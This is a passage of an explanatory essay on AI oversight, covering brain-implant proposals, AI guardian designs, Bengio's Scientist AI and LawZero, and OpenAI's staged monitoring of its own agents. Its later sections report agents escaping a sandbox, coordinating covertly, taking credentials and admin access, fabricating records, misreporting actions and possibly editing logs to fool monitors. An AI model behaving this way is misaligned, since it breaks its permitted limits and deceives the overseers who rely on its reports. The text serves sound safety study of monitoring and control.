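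Jiang answers that the user must recognise and confirm a decoded thought before it counts as hers. This safeguard is sound, but it conflicts with the purpose of the faster link. If she confirms each action, the system runs only as fast as she can choose, perhaps 10 bits per second. It runs faster if she lets the AI act on unconfirmed signals, but then she controls less of what it does. Designers can find a reasonable balance for a cursor, where she can correct a mistake with another click. That balance would be much harder to find for a layer that manages someone's money or directs other AI systems.

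Stimulation would let the layer influence its owner directly. A device that can produce sensations, or later alter moods, could make one option feel better than another. Phones and advertisements already shape what people want, as defenders of merging can fairly point out, but a phone is easier to put down. One Neuralink participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, according to Tesla Mag. For someone who cannot otherwise operate a computer, switching it off means losing a large part of daily life. Musk has said that surgeons can remove the device, but a person whose judgment the layer had already changed might not want it removed.

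A brain interface would reduce the risk only if what happens still depended on what the person wanted. If the digital layer came to do nearly all of someone's remembering and deciding, it is unclear whether the person would have kept pace with AI or been replaced by one. The person may survive such a change if it is gradual, as a woman of 70 is still the person she was at seven, and notebooks and phones already do some of their owners' remembering without making them into someone else. But a merged being could count as the same person by any ordinary test and still pursue goals that came mostly from the layer.

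### Attacks, access and the pace of trials

An implant that connects to other software gives attackers another way in. Someone who took over the decoder could give orders in the user's name, and someone who intercepted the signal could learn things the user never chose to say. Neuralink restored much of Arbaugh's performance through software updates after most of his implant's threads had come loose, but whoever controls such updates can also change how the connection behaves after the operation. Banks and hospitals manage comparable problems with encryption, restricted access and separate backups. An implant that only reads movement signals also limits the damage, since an attacker could move the cursor but could not plant an idea. Protection would be weaker in the device Musk had in mind, which would run in both directions and stay connected to a powerful AI system that might itself be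 the threat.

Unequal access, which Musk warned about, is still a hypothetical danger, because in late 2026 the only people with implants are a few dozen with severe disabilities. Supporters can point to mobile phones, which were once expensive and rare but reached most of the world within a few decades. Implants, unlike phones, require brain surgery, and a few decades may be too long if they give their users a large advantage. If the advantage is small, unequal access would do less harm, but the layer would also do little to reduce the risk from AI.

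Progress on brain interfaces has been slow so far. In 2017 Musk expected a commercial product in about four years, but almost ten years later the pivotal trial has only just received permission to begin. Neuralink's best rate rose 19% between June 2024 and October 2026, from 9.51 to 11.32 bits per second. By Srikumar and Nguyen's count, the share of AI agents' tools that take direct action more than doubled in little more than half that time.

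Musk wrote on 31 December 2025 that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to an almost entirely automated procedure, Becker's Hospital Review reports. He also said the implant's threads would pass through the dura, the membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to remove it. These changes could shorten each operation considerably, but they would not by themselves shorten the trials, which have to follow patients long enough to find late complications. Neuralink's report of no serious adverse events from its device is encouraging, but about 30 patients are too few to reveal a rare one. Healthy people would also need stronger evidence of safety than patients do, because a risk to the brain that someone may reasonably accept to regain a voice may not be worth taking for somewhat faster control of a computer.

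### AI systems joined to nobody

Even if all these problems were solved and a safe, cheap implant gave everyone a loyal AI layer, companies could still build AI systems with no person attached. An implant would not restrict those systems or give its owner special access to them.

Supporters of merging can reply that people with a layer would be able to compete, because an AI working closely with each person could help them notice a dangerous system sooner and respond with comparable intelligence. This is probably the best case for an AI layer as a safety measure, and it does not require the layer to be perfect. Its weakness is that people take time to respond. For example, one company that defends computer networks against intrusion might let its AI act alone, while another has its AI wait for a human with an implant to approve each step. If the human needs half a second and the intruder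 needs a hundredth of a second, the second company loses unless it lets its AI act first and explain later. Competition would then push both companies towards AI that acts without waiting for a human, with or without an implant.

A government could require companies to put every powerful AI system under the authority of a person with a brain interface, but that rule would itself be a regulatory overlay, and inspectors would have to check that companies obeyed it. People who noticed a dangerous system would also need a way to stop it, such as blocking its actions or withdrawing its access. Those controls have to be attached to the AI system or the computers it runs on, and they work just as well when someone gives the order by keyboard.

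## Proposals for a second AI that checks the first

A control that can block an AI system or cut off its access helps only if someone or something decides when to use it. Agents act too often for people to make every decision, so many researchers would leave most of these decisions to a second AI system. In September 2016, three months after Musk described his AI layer, Amitai and Oren Etzioni's *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* called for research on an early version of this idea, "AI Guardians", which would check whether AI systems in use follow the law and people's values.

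### The Etzionis' guardians

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that societies have always had supervisors. Accountants check businesses and principals check teachers, forming a second layer of people who correct the first. The Etzionis argued that AI needed a second layer too, but that people alone could not supply it.

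The first reason given for a second AI was that AI systems keep learning after release. A system may drift far from its programmers' guidelines, and no person can follow the changes as they happen and judge whether they are legal. The second reason was that AI systems are opaque. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, most people lack the training to understand them, and some systems grow so large that even their programmers cannot follow them. The third was that AI systems increasingly make choices on their own. Automatic emergency brakes, for example, already stopped cars without the driver acting, and some drivers complained of false alarms or of brakes that kept the car going straight while they tried to steer.

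The first reason fits today's language models less well than the self-driving cars the Etzionis had in mind. Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so it changes mainly when they replace it with a new version. The other two reasons have become stronger because models are now much larger and agents make many more choices without asking anyone.

The Etzionis described five kinds of guardian:

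- An interrogator finds out why something happened. A company whose new drones keep crashing could use one to learn whether the cause was sabotage by workers, a flaw in the drone's design or a flaw in the AI that flies it.
- An auditor reviews past decisions. Some hospitals use a system called APACHE to help choose treatments in intensive care, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may find it hard to go against its advice. The hospital would therefore want an audit of those decisions.
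- A monitor runs alongside the working system. In a self-driving car, it would make sure that the car did not learn to speed by copying other drivers.
- An enforcer responds to a violation. If hackers keep breaking into a military contractor's computers, it warns the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignores the warnings, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance.
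- An ethics bot works out its owner's moral preferences from what the owner has done in the past, and passes them on to the owner's other software. A financial program might then invest only in green companies and make a yearly donation to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

The monitor is closest to the software AI companies now run on their own agents. Interrogators and auditors act after harm has happened, though they can help prevent further harm. The enforcer would need the most care, because a contractor that lost its clearance over a false alarm could go out of business.

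The ethics bot gives the AI goals, whereas the others check whether the AI keeps to them. The Etzionis meant it for choices the law leaves to each person, such as whether to give to charity or donate an organ. Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to such choices. A man who gave nothing to charity while paying off his debts may want to give once he has money to spare, but an ethics bot could easily classify him as someone who does not care.

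### The circuit-breaker comparison

The Etzionis argued that a guardian needs only enough intelligence to avoid being outwitted by the system it checks. If it had to be more intelligent than that system, it would be at least as hard to build and might be just as dangerous. They compared the guardian to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than a home's electrical system but very reliable. A person can also trip the breaker in an emergency.

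A circuit breaker can be simple because it measures current, and too much current overheats the wires whether it powers a kettle or a heater. Engineers can build an AI guardian in the same way wherever the harm has a simple, measurable sign. A speed limiter compares the car's speed with the limit, however sophisticated the driving software is. Similar limits could apply to the money an agent spends or the computers it can contact.

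But even in a house, a circuit breaker misses some electrical dangers. A 16-amp breaker protects the wiring, but a current of well under one amp through the body can kill a person. Electricians therefore fit another device that compares the current flowing out with the current coming back and cuts the power if some is leaking, perhaps through a person. This works because engineers knew about the danger and found something to measure. Many harmful acts by an AI agent have no measurable sign like this. An email that gives away a trade secret may have the same length, recipient and format as a harmless one, so the guardian has to understand what it means. To do that well, the guardian may need to be nearly as capable as the agent that wrote the email.

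Also unlike an appliance, an agent that cannot finish a task by one route may look for a way around the breaker. The comparison therefore works best for limits that hold whatever the agent tries, such as having no connection to the internet. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) wrote in a second article from the same year, *Keeping AI Legal*, that guardians would have to become smarter as the systems they oversee improve. They seem to have had something quite different in mind by then, since a circuit breaker does not need upgrading when appliances become more intelligent.

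### Guardians in court and in business

In the second article, which concerns the law, Etzioni and Etzioni imagine that African American customers sue a bank for turning down a disproportionate number of their loan applications. The bank replies that an AI program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank had told the supplier not to use race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. The customers then show that the program refused African Americans whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it accepted.

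This establishes harm, but the court still has to decide who is responsible, because the law usually punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The bank may have secretly asked for a program that used race, or the program may have learned from the data that race could stand in for class, education and geography. The Etzionis argue that no expert witness could settle this by reading the program, so the court needs an AI system to examine it.

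An interrogator could probably answer part of the question by resubmitting thousands of applications with one detail changed, such as the zip code, and recording which changes turned an approval into a refusal. That would show what the program responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. To learn whether the bank had asked for discrimination, the court would still need emails, contracts and training records, which human investigators already know how to get.

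Etzioni and Etzioni would also give guardians some authority over people. Passengers should be able to override a self-driving car to reach a hospital quickly, but a drunk passenger should not be able to use the override to speed. A program could therefore assess each override and pull the car over if the person began to drive dangerously. The Etzionis also worried about too much enforcement, because most people break some law at some point and free societies do not try to catch them every time. They wanted the law to require guardians that audit surveillance programs, and they wanted every system, including the guardians, to have an off switch. They admitted that they had "no new answer" to the old question of who guards the guardians.

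The consultancy Gartner promotes a commercial version of the idea called "guardian agents", which it defines as AI designed to monitor other AI. According to Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, these agents develop in three phases, first checking the quality of an AI system's output, then observing and explaining how the system works, and finally shutting down systems that go wrong. Gartner uses the term loosely, since one of its examples is an agent that tells parents whether their teenager has arrived safely by car, which doesn't involve overseeing an AI. Gartner expects guardian agents to disrupt security operations and human monitoring by 2029. A market research firm, Precedence Research, predicts that yearly sales of products for managing AI trust, risk and security will reach US$21 billion by 2035, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from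 AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Both forecasts come from firms that sell business advice or market reports, and neither is evidence that the products work.

### Scientist AI

The Etzionis thought that AI guardians would respect the privacy of those they checked because they would have no motives or interests of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, doubts this is true of AI as companies now build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training. A model first learns to imitate text people have written, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or deceive them. A guardian trained the same way could have the same faults as the agent it checks.

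The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. The proposal defines an agent as something with intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world. A Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. One part of it would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a medicine would lower a patient's blood pressure, it might give a probability of 0.8, but it would have no preference about whether the patient took the medicine.

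The developers would also train the system to distinguish what people claim from what is true. If someone writes online that the earth is flat, the system would treat it as a fact that the person wrote this and separately estimate whether the earth is flat. It could then learn from lies, threats and boasts as evidence about the people who wrote them, without learning to imitate that behavior.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026), a later paper that discusses the design, uses the example of an agent about to install a software patch. In a hospital, the check might go as follows.

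1. The agent proposes to install the patch on the hospital's servers tonight.
2. The Scientist AI lists the plausible interpretations of the hospital's safety rule. If the rule forbids "disrupting patient care", one interpretation covers only failures of medical equipment, while another also covers ten minutes without access to patients' records.
3. It estimates the probability that the patch would break the rule under at least one of these interpretations.
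4. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch. The hospital can then ask a person to decide or fall back on a simpler system.

The second step is meant to answer the objection that nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm. Lawmakers have the same difficulty, and people with enough at stake find loopholes in the laws. A guardrail that considers several interpretations is less likely to rely on a wrong one. This improves on a fixed list of forbidden actions, but the system can consider only the interpretations it comes up with. It would also block more actions as it considered more interpretations, because almost any action breaks some interpretation of a vague rule. On a strict view of privacy, for example, the agent should not open a patient's file at all.

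An agent might also try to get an action approved by describing a situation that cannot occur. The probability of harm in a given situation is a ratio:

probability of harm given the situation = probability of the situation and harm together ÷ probability of the situation

If the situation is impossible, both numbers on the right are zero and no answer is more correct than another. The guardrail would therefore reject requests that assume something impossible or extremely unlikely. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

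### The harm threshold

A Scientist AI needs a rule for turning its theories into a decision. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already worked out the mathematics of several such rules in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each theory starts with a weight that reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. The system then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to what happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This process, called Bayesian updating, shifts weight toward the theories that predict well.

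The simplest rule blocks the action if the weighted average of the theories' predictions is above the threshold. Suppose the system has three theories about the hospital's patch.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The patch slows the servers | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The patch conflicts with the software that sets drug doses | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
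| Average | | | 0.0332 |

If the threshold is 0.05, the patch passes, because the average estimated risk is about 0.033. But 90% of that risk comes from one theory, and if that theory is true, the patch is more likely than not to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote works well only if the majority agrees with that member. A more cautious committee would listen to whichever member predicts the most harm. The cautious rule does this but considers only plausible theories, so that one absurd theory cannot block every action. In the hospital example, the most pessimistic plausible theory gives a 0.6 probability of harm, far above the 0.05 threshold, so the rule blocks the patch.

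The result depends on what counts as plausible. The 2024 paper ranks the theories from the heaviest to the lightest, and keeps a theory if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all heavier theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. For the third theory, the weights in the bracket add up to 1, so it counts only if α is 0.05 or less. If α were 0.1, the system would keep the first two theories and the worst of them would give 0.01. The cautious rule would then let the patch through, just as the average did.

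A designer who wants a guarantee has to choose a much smaller α. Bengio and colleagues prove that the worst plausible theory will never understate the true risk, except with a probability of at most δ, provided that

α < δ × starting weight of the true theory

Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 0.01 and the hospital accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the system may have to consider theories with only about one two-thousandth of the total weight. The hospital also does not know which theory is true, so it can only guess the starting weight to use in the formula.

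They also give a cautious rule that needs no α. It picks the theory with the largest product in the last column of the table and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the hospital example, this is again the third theory, so the rule blocks the patch. The proof for this rule requires a large number of independent data points. An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next.

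Every one of these guarantees also assumes that the true theory is on the list, which may well be false because world models are incomplete. If the patch would lock the doctors out because of an expired licence, and none of the three theories mentions licences, no way of weighing the theories will reveal the danger. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. They suggest that a system might work with partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong before they do something risky. Such a system would not need one complete and correct theory, but its designers would still have to show that the partial theories it considered included the important ones.

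### What caution costs

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and learns more about how the rewards work from the reward it receives each time. If any reward exceeds a certain limit, the game "explodes" and ends. The agent prefers high rewards, but the highest ones are harmful, much as a company's profits may conflict with safety.

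The results are averages over 10,000 games. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. This is rather discouraging because the game was an easy case for the cautious rule, with only 1,024 possible reward patterns to consider and the true one always among them.

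The game also included a guardrail that "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. Even this one allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because small risks add up over many actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

An agent may take thousands of actions. To keep the total risk over 1,000 independent actions below 1%, a guardrail would have to keep the risk of each below about one in 100,000. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate well, and a guardrail that overestimated them even slightly would block a lot of harmless work. Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a limit on how much a cautious rule could overestimate harm. As a possible remedy, they mention a human mentor who shows the agent what harmless behaviour looks like.

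Blocking an action may itself cause harm. Suppose the hospital's patch has a 3% chance of disrupting care, but without it there is a 10% chance that criminals break in and shut down the servers. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 2% would block the patch and leave the hospital in more danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rule that blocks an action only if it raises the probability of harm by more than a set amount compared with doing nothing. This rule would allow the patch because the patch makes harm less likely. However, the rule depends on an accurate estimate of what happens if the system does nothing. When doing nothing looks very dangerous, the rule will also allow actions that are quite dangerous themselves.

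### The verified gatekeeper

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a stricter design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which a gatekeeper allows an action only after checking it against a mathematical description of safety. Bengio and colleagues, who built on this design, describe its three parts: a world model that describes how the world responds to actions, a safety specification that lists unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks whether an action could lead to one of those states. The safety guarantee may be absolute or probabilistic.

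An insulin pump gives a simplified example. Suppose an AI system proposes doses for a patient whose blood sugar is 9 millimoles per litre. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1.5 and 2.5 millimoles per litre. The specification requires it to stay at or above 4. If the AI proposes three units, the verifier calculates that blood sugar could fall by as much as 7.5, to 1.5, which would violate the specification.

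9 − (3 × 2.5) = 1.5

This is below 4, so the gatekeeper refuses the dose. A dose of two units would bring the patient down to 4 at worst, so the gatekeeper allows it. The verifier can check a dose without information about how the AI chose it or whether the AI can be trusted. It can also be much simpler than the AI, because checking one dose is easier than finding the best one. The circuit-breaker comparison fits well here.

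But suppose the patient goes for a long run after taking the two units. Exercise also lowers blood sugar, but the world model leaves it out, so the patient's blood sugar falls below 4 even though the verifier's arithmetic was correct. The proof applies only to the world model, so people still have to show by experiment that the model matches the patient. Medical engineers can do this for a pump because they know most of what matters and can add a safety margin for the rest. Nobody has a comparable model for an agent that reads email, negotiates with suppliers and writes software. "Harm" would also be as hard to define in a specification for such work as in a law. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how the whole programme can succeed.

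Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop gatekeepers of this kind and made Dalrymple its director. One of the programme's first aims was to give experts mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications that a computer can check. These tools would be useful for power grids or medical devices even if a gatekeeper for general-purpose agents proved impossible.

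The Bayesian oracle is a version of the gatekeeper that replaces a single world model with many weighted theories. It gives up certainty about any one model but offers some protection if the leading model is wrong. A careful designer might use both, requiring a proof where the world model is good and applying a harm threshold everywhere else.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A year later it had about 40 employees. Patriquin reports that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, and that its managers had not yet decided what the eventual product would be.

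LawZero's main result published in 2026 is a theoretical argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues that training is very unlikely to produce a Scientist AI with dangerous hidden goals. The central requirement is that training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. A system rewarded for making its predictions come true might learn to manipulate the people who read them. LawZero's system learns from a fixed set of data, and its score depends only on how well it explains that data, so it would gain nothing from such manipulation.

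Hidden goals could still arise by accident. To cause a serious disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, across many questions or by a very large amount. The paper puts a limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R measures how rare dangerous predictors are. It is the largest share of them in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

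The inequality is useful only if both R and C are small, which has been argued but not measured. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster would require many precise errors that fit together, which random variation is unlikely to produce. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training favours such errors. The argument is plausible, but neural networks have often learned things that their developers did not intend, and a dangerous behaviour might be closely linked to something that training does reward. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

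The 2025 paper gave a related reason for optimism. Scientist AI would give more weight to shorter theories, and a theory with a secret goal is longer because it must also describe the goal. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so a goal that took only ten bits to describe would divide the weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This makes theories with elaborate schemes unlikely, but it does not prove that the neural network evaluating the theories contains no such schemes. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could contain beliefs that it never puts into words.

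Even if the safety case is correct, it covers only the guardian's own goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and attempts to trick the system with carefully written inputs. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. An honest guardian with little information about drug-dosing software would still approve the hospital's harmful patch. To find out how often this happens, LawZero would have to run the guardrail on real agents and measure its miss and false-alarm rates.

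Parts of the design are also unfinished. The 2026 paper states what the process that separates claims from facts must achieve, but does not give a complete algorithm for it. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, partly for computing power. When it announced the funding, LawZero (2026) still described guardrails for today's leading models as something it expected Scientist AI to provide. *AI Safety* treats a finished Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement, alongside independent verification and controls on the systems that agents use.

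The first guardrails may also differ from the system in the safety case. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed first adapting existing language models to estimate risk and briefly explain their estimates, then training a Scientist AI from scratch. The adapted models would come from the kind of training that Bengio distrusts, but they would be available much sooner and would work much like the monitors that AI companies already run on their own agents.

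## How monitoring works inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use AI models to check what their own agents do. These monitors have no safety case like the one LawZero is developing for Scientist AI, but they run on real work every day. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes one such system stage by stage.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models grew quickly. In March, a single model read the reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), monitors checked every evaluation, use of tools and reinforcement learning run involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which has advanced hacking skills. In reinforcement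 learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The monitors also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by somewhat less capable models.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of this expansion followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside a tool for storing software packages. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

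OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, but they were not active in these evaluations, so a more accurate monitor would have made no difference. The company seems to have relied on the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers also found weaknesses and incomplete coverage in the version of the monitoring system that OpenAI used up to 21 July.

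### From activation probe to human responder

OpenAI's system has four automated stages, numbered from 0 to 3, followed by human responders. The early stages use little compute per check and cover a lot of activity, while the later ones use more and check only what the earlier ones pass on. An invented case shows what each stage contributes. An engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow test. The agent finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it to log in to a database.

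Stage 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation a by a fixed weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers. A high score means the current activations resemble those in the bad examples. In the invented case, the score might rise as the agent decides to use the password, before it has logged in. The probe outputs only a flag, with no explanation of what the agent is doing.

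Probes add little computation because they read activations that the model has to compute anyway. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for every token it writes, and a simple probe that reads 10,000 activations adds only 10,000 more. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest on the forum LessWrong, estimates that probes add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, while a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double that cost. The digest was discussing monitors that look for misuse by customers, but the same calculation applies to monitors for agents.

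OpenAI sets its probes to miss as little as possible, but it is still finding out whether they recognise previously unseen kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next stage. Internal Codex use and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to that stage, which NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity.

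At stage 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and it looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It then judges whether the case needs investigation. In the invented case, it would probably detect a line in the agent's reasoning such as "this password should still work".

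For advanced training runs and Codex, the reviewer does this at the end of each of the agent's turns, and whenever the agent fills its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and has to summarise its earlier work. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges part of the difference arose because it wrote the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind.

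Stage 2 is itself an agent. It receives the flagged case and reconstructs what happened. To do this, it can read the working agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It might discover that the engineer had given the working agent permission to use the password an hour earlier, which would make the alarm false. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that somebody may have to stop, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment investigator collects behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

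Investigations of this kind can be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, METR used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on this, or about $300 per transcript. A person would need about 50 hours to read a single transcript of a million tokens, so METR could hardly have done the work without AI. Most cases that reach OpenAI's investigators are presumably much smaller.

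Stage 3 applies only to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other automatic records from the computers involved, and information about earlier incidents to decide whether to alert a person. This matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. In the invented case, the agent might write that the login had failed, while the database's log shows that the agent copied 40,000 records. For less sensitive work, the security investigator at stage 2 can alert people directly.

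Comparing an agent's transcript with the network log is only as reliable as the records themselves, because an agent that could edit both could make them agree. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI, in guidelines of 29 September on training with reinforcement learning, recommended storing transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards.

Human responders receive the remaining security alerts. The most urgent ones usually reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts automatically pause the work while they respond. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of receiving an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese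 technology site IT之家. It operates in the systems that run the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch.

The main demand at this point is on people's time. Diario TI reports that false alarms are still too common for OpenAI to page staff around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at night. Alerts from other work page people during office hours, except for internal Codex use, where paging is switched off. The invented password case would therefore produce a report but not page anyone.

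In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At that rate, a company that spends $10 million running its agents would spend another $2 million monitoring them. Having an equally capable model read everything might instead cost about $10 million.

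### A million sessions

An example shows the value of several stages. Its rates are invented because OpenAI has not published its detection rates, according to Diario TI. A company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The probes catch 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewing model receives the flagged sessions and a random 5% of the rest. Of the sessions it receives, it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The investigating agent catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%.

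The probes flag 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, and the random sample catches, on average, 0.25 of the five they miss. The probes also flag 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, and the random sample adds about 45,000 more.

harmful sessions sent on = 95 + (0.05 × 5) = 95.25

harmless sessions sent on = 99,990 + (0.05 × 899,910) ≈ 144,986

| Stage | Harmful in | Harmful sent on | Harmless in | Harmless sent on |
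|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and random sample | 100 | 95.25 | 999,900 | 144,986 |
| Reviewing model | 95.25 | 85.7 | 144,986 | 2,900 |
| Investigating agent | 85.7 | 77.2 | 2,900 | 145 |

People therefore receive about 77 true alerts and 145 false ones. About one in three is real, which is workable. If each alert takes half an hour to check, all 222 take 111 hours, or about three weeks of work for one person. If the company had sent the probes' flags straight to people, they would have had to check about 100,000 sessions to find 95 harmful ones.

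But the company misses 23 of the 100 harmful sessions, even though no single stage misses more than 10% of those that reach it. Each added stage removes false alarms but also loses some real cases. Whether 23 misses are acceptable depends on what the agents did. Some misconduct is fairly minor, such as removing a check that was slowing down the work, but a single escape from a sandbox could be serious.

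As with the bank's payments, alerts are less reliable when harm is rarer. If ten of the million sessions were harmful, only about one alert in 20 would be real. Reviewers who find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

In this example, the random sample makes up nearly a third of what the reviewing model reads, but the company would have to run about four million sessions for the sample to catch one extra harmful case. The sample is mainly useful for finding behaviour that the probes do not recognise. If agents developed a new bad habit that appeared in 1,000 sessions and never triggered a probe, the sample would include about 50 of those sessions, and about 40 would reach human reviewers.

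The calculation optimistically assumes that the later rates hold for the sessions that actually reach each stage. A harmless session that a probe and a reviewer have already flagged probably looks suspicious for some reason, so the investigator might wrongly flag 20% of such sessions instead of 5%. People would then receive 580 false alerts. In a harmful session, an agent's explanation that almost convinces the reviewer may also convince the investigator, especially if the company built both from the same model. Stage 3 offers some protection because network logs do not depend on the agent's explanation.

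OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts to measure their miss rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another source of test cases, "auditor agents" that change a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would have caught this behavior. This is probably better than waiting for rare failures in normal use, although the auditors may not uncover everything an agent might do.

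### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. Its engineers also had this attack in mind when they expanded the monitors after the incident, so the monitors may do worse on a new attack. Still, the replay shows that the evidence was in the transcripts and that an automated system could find it early.

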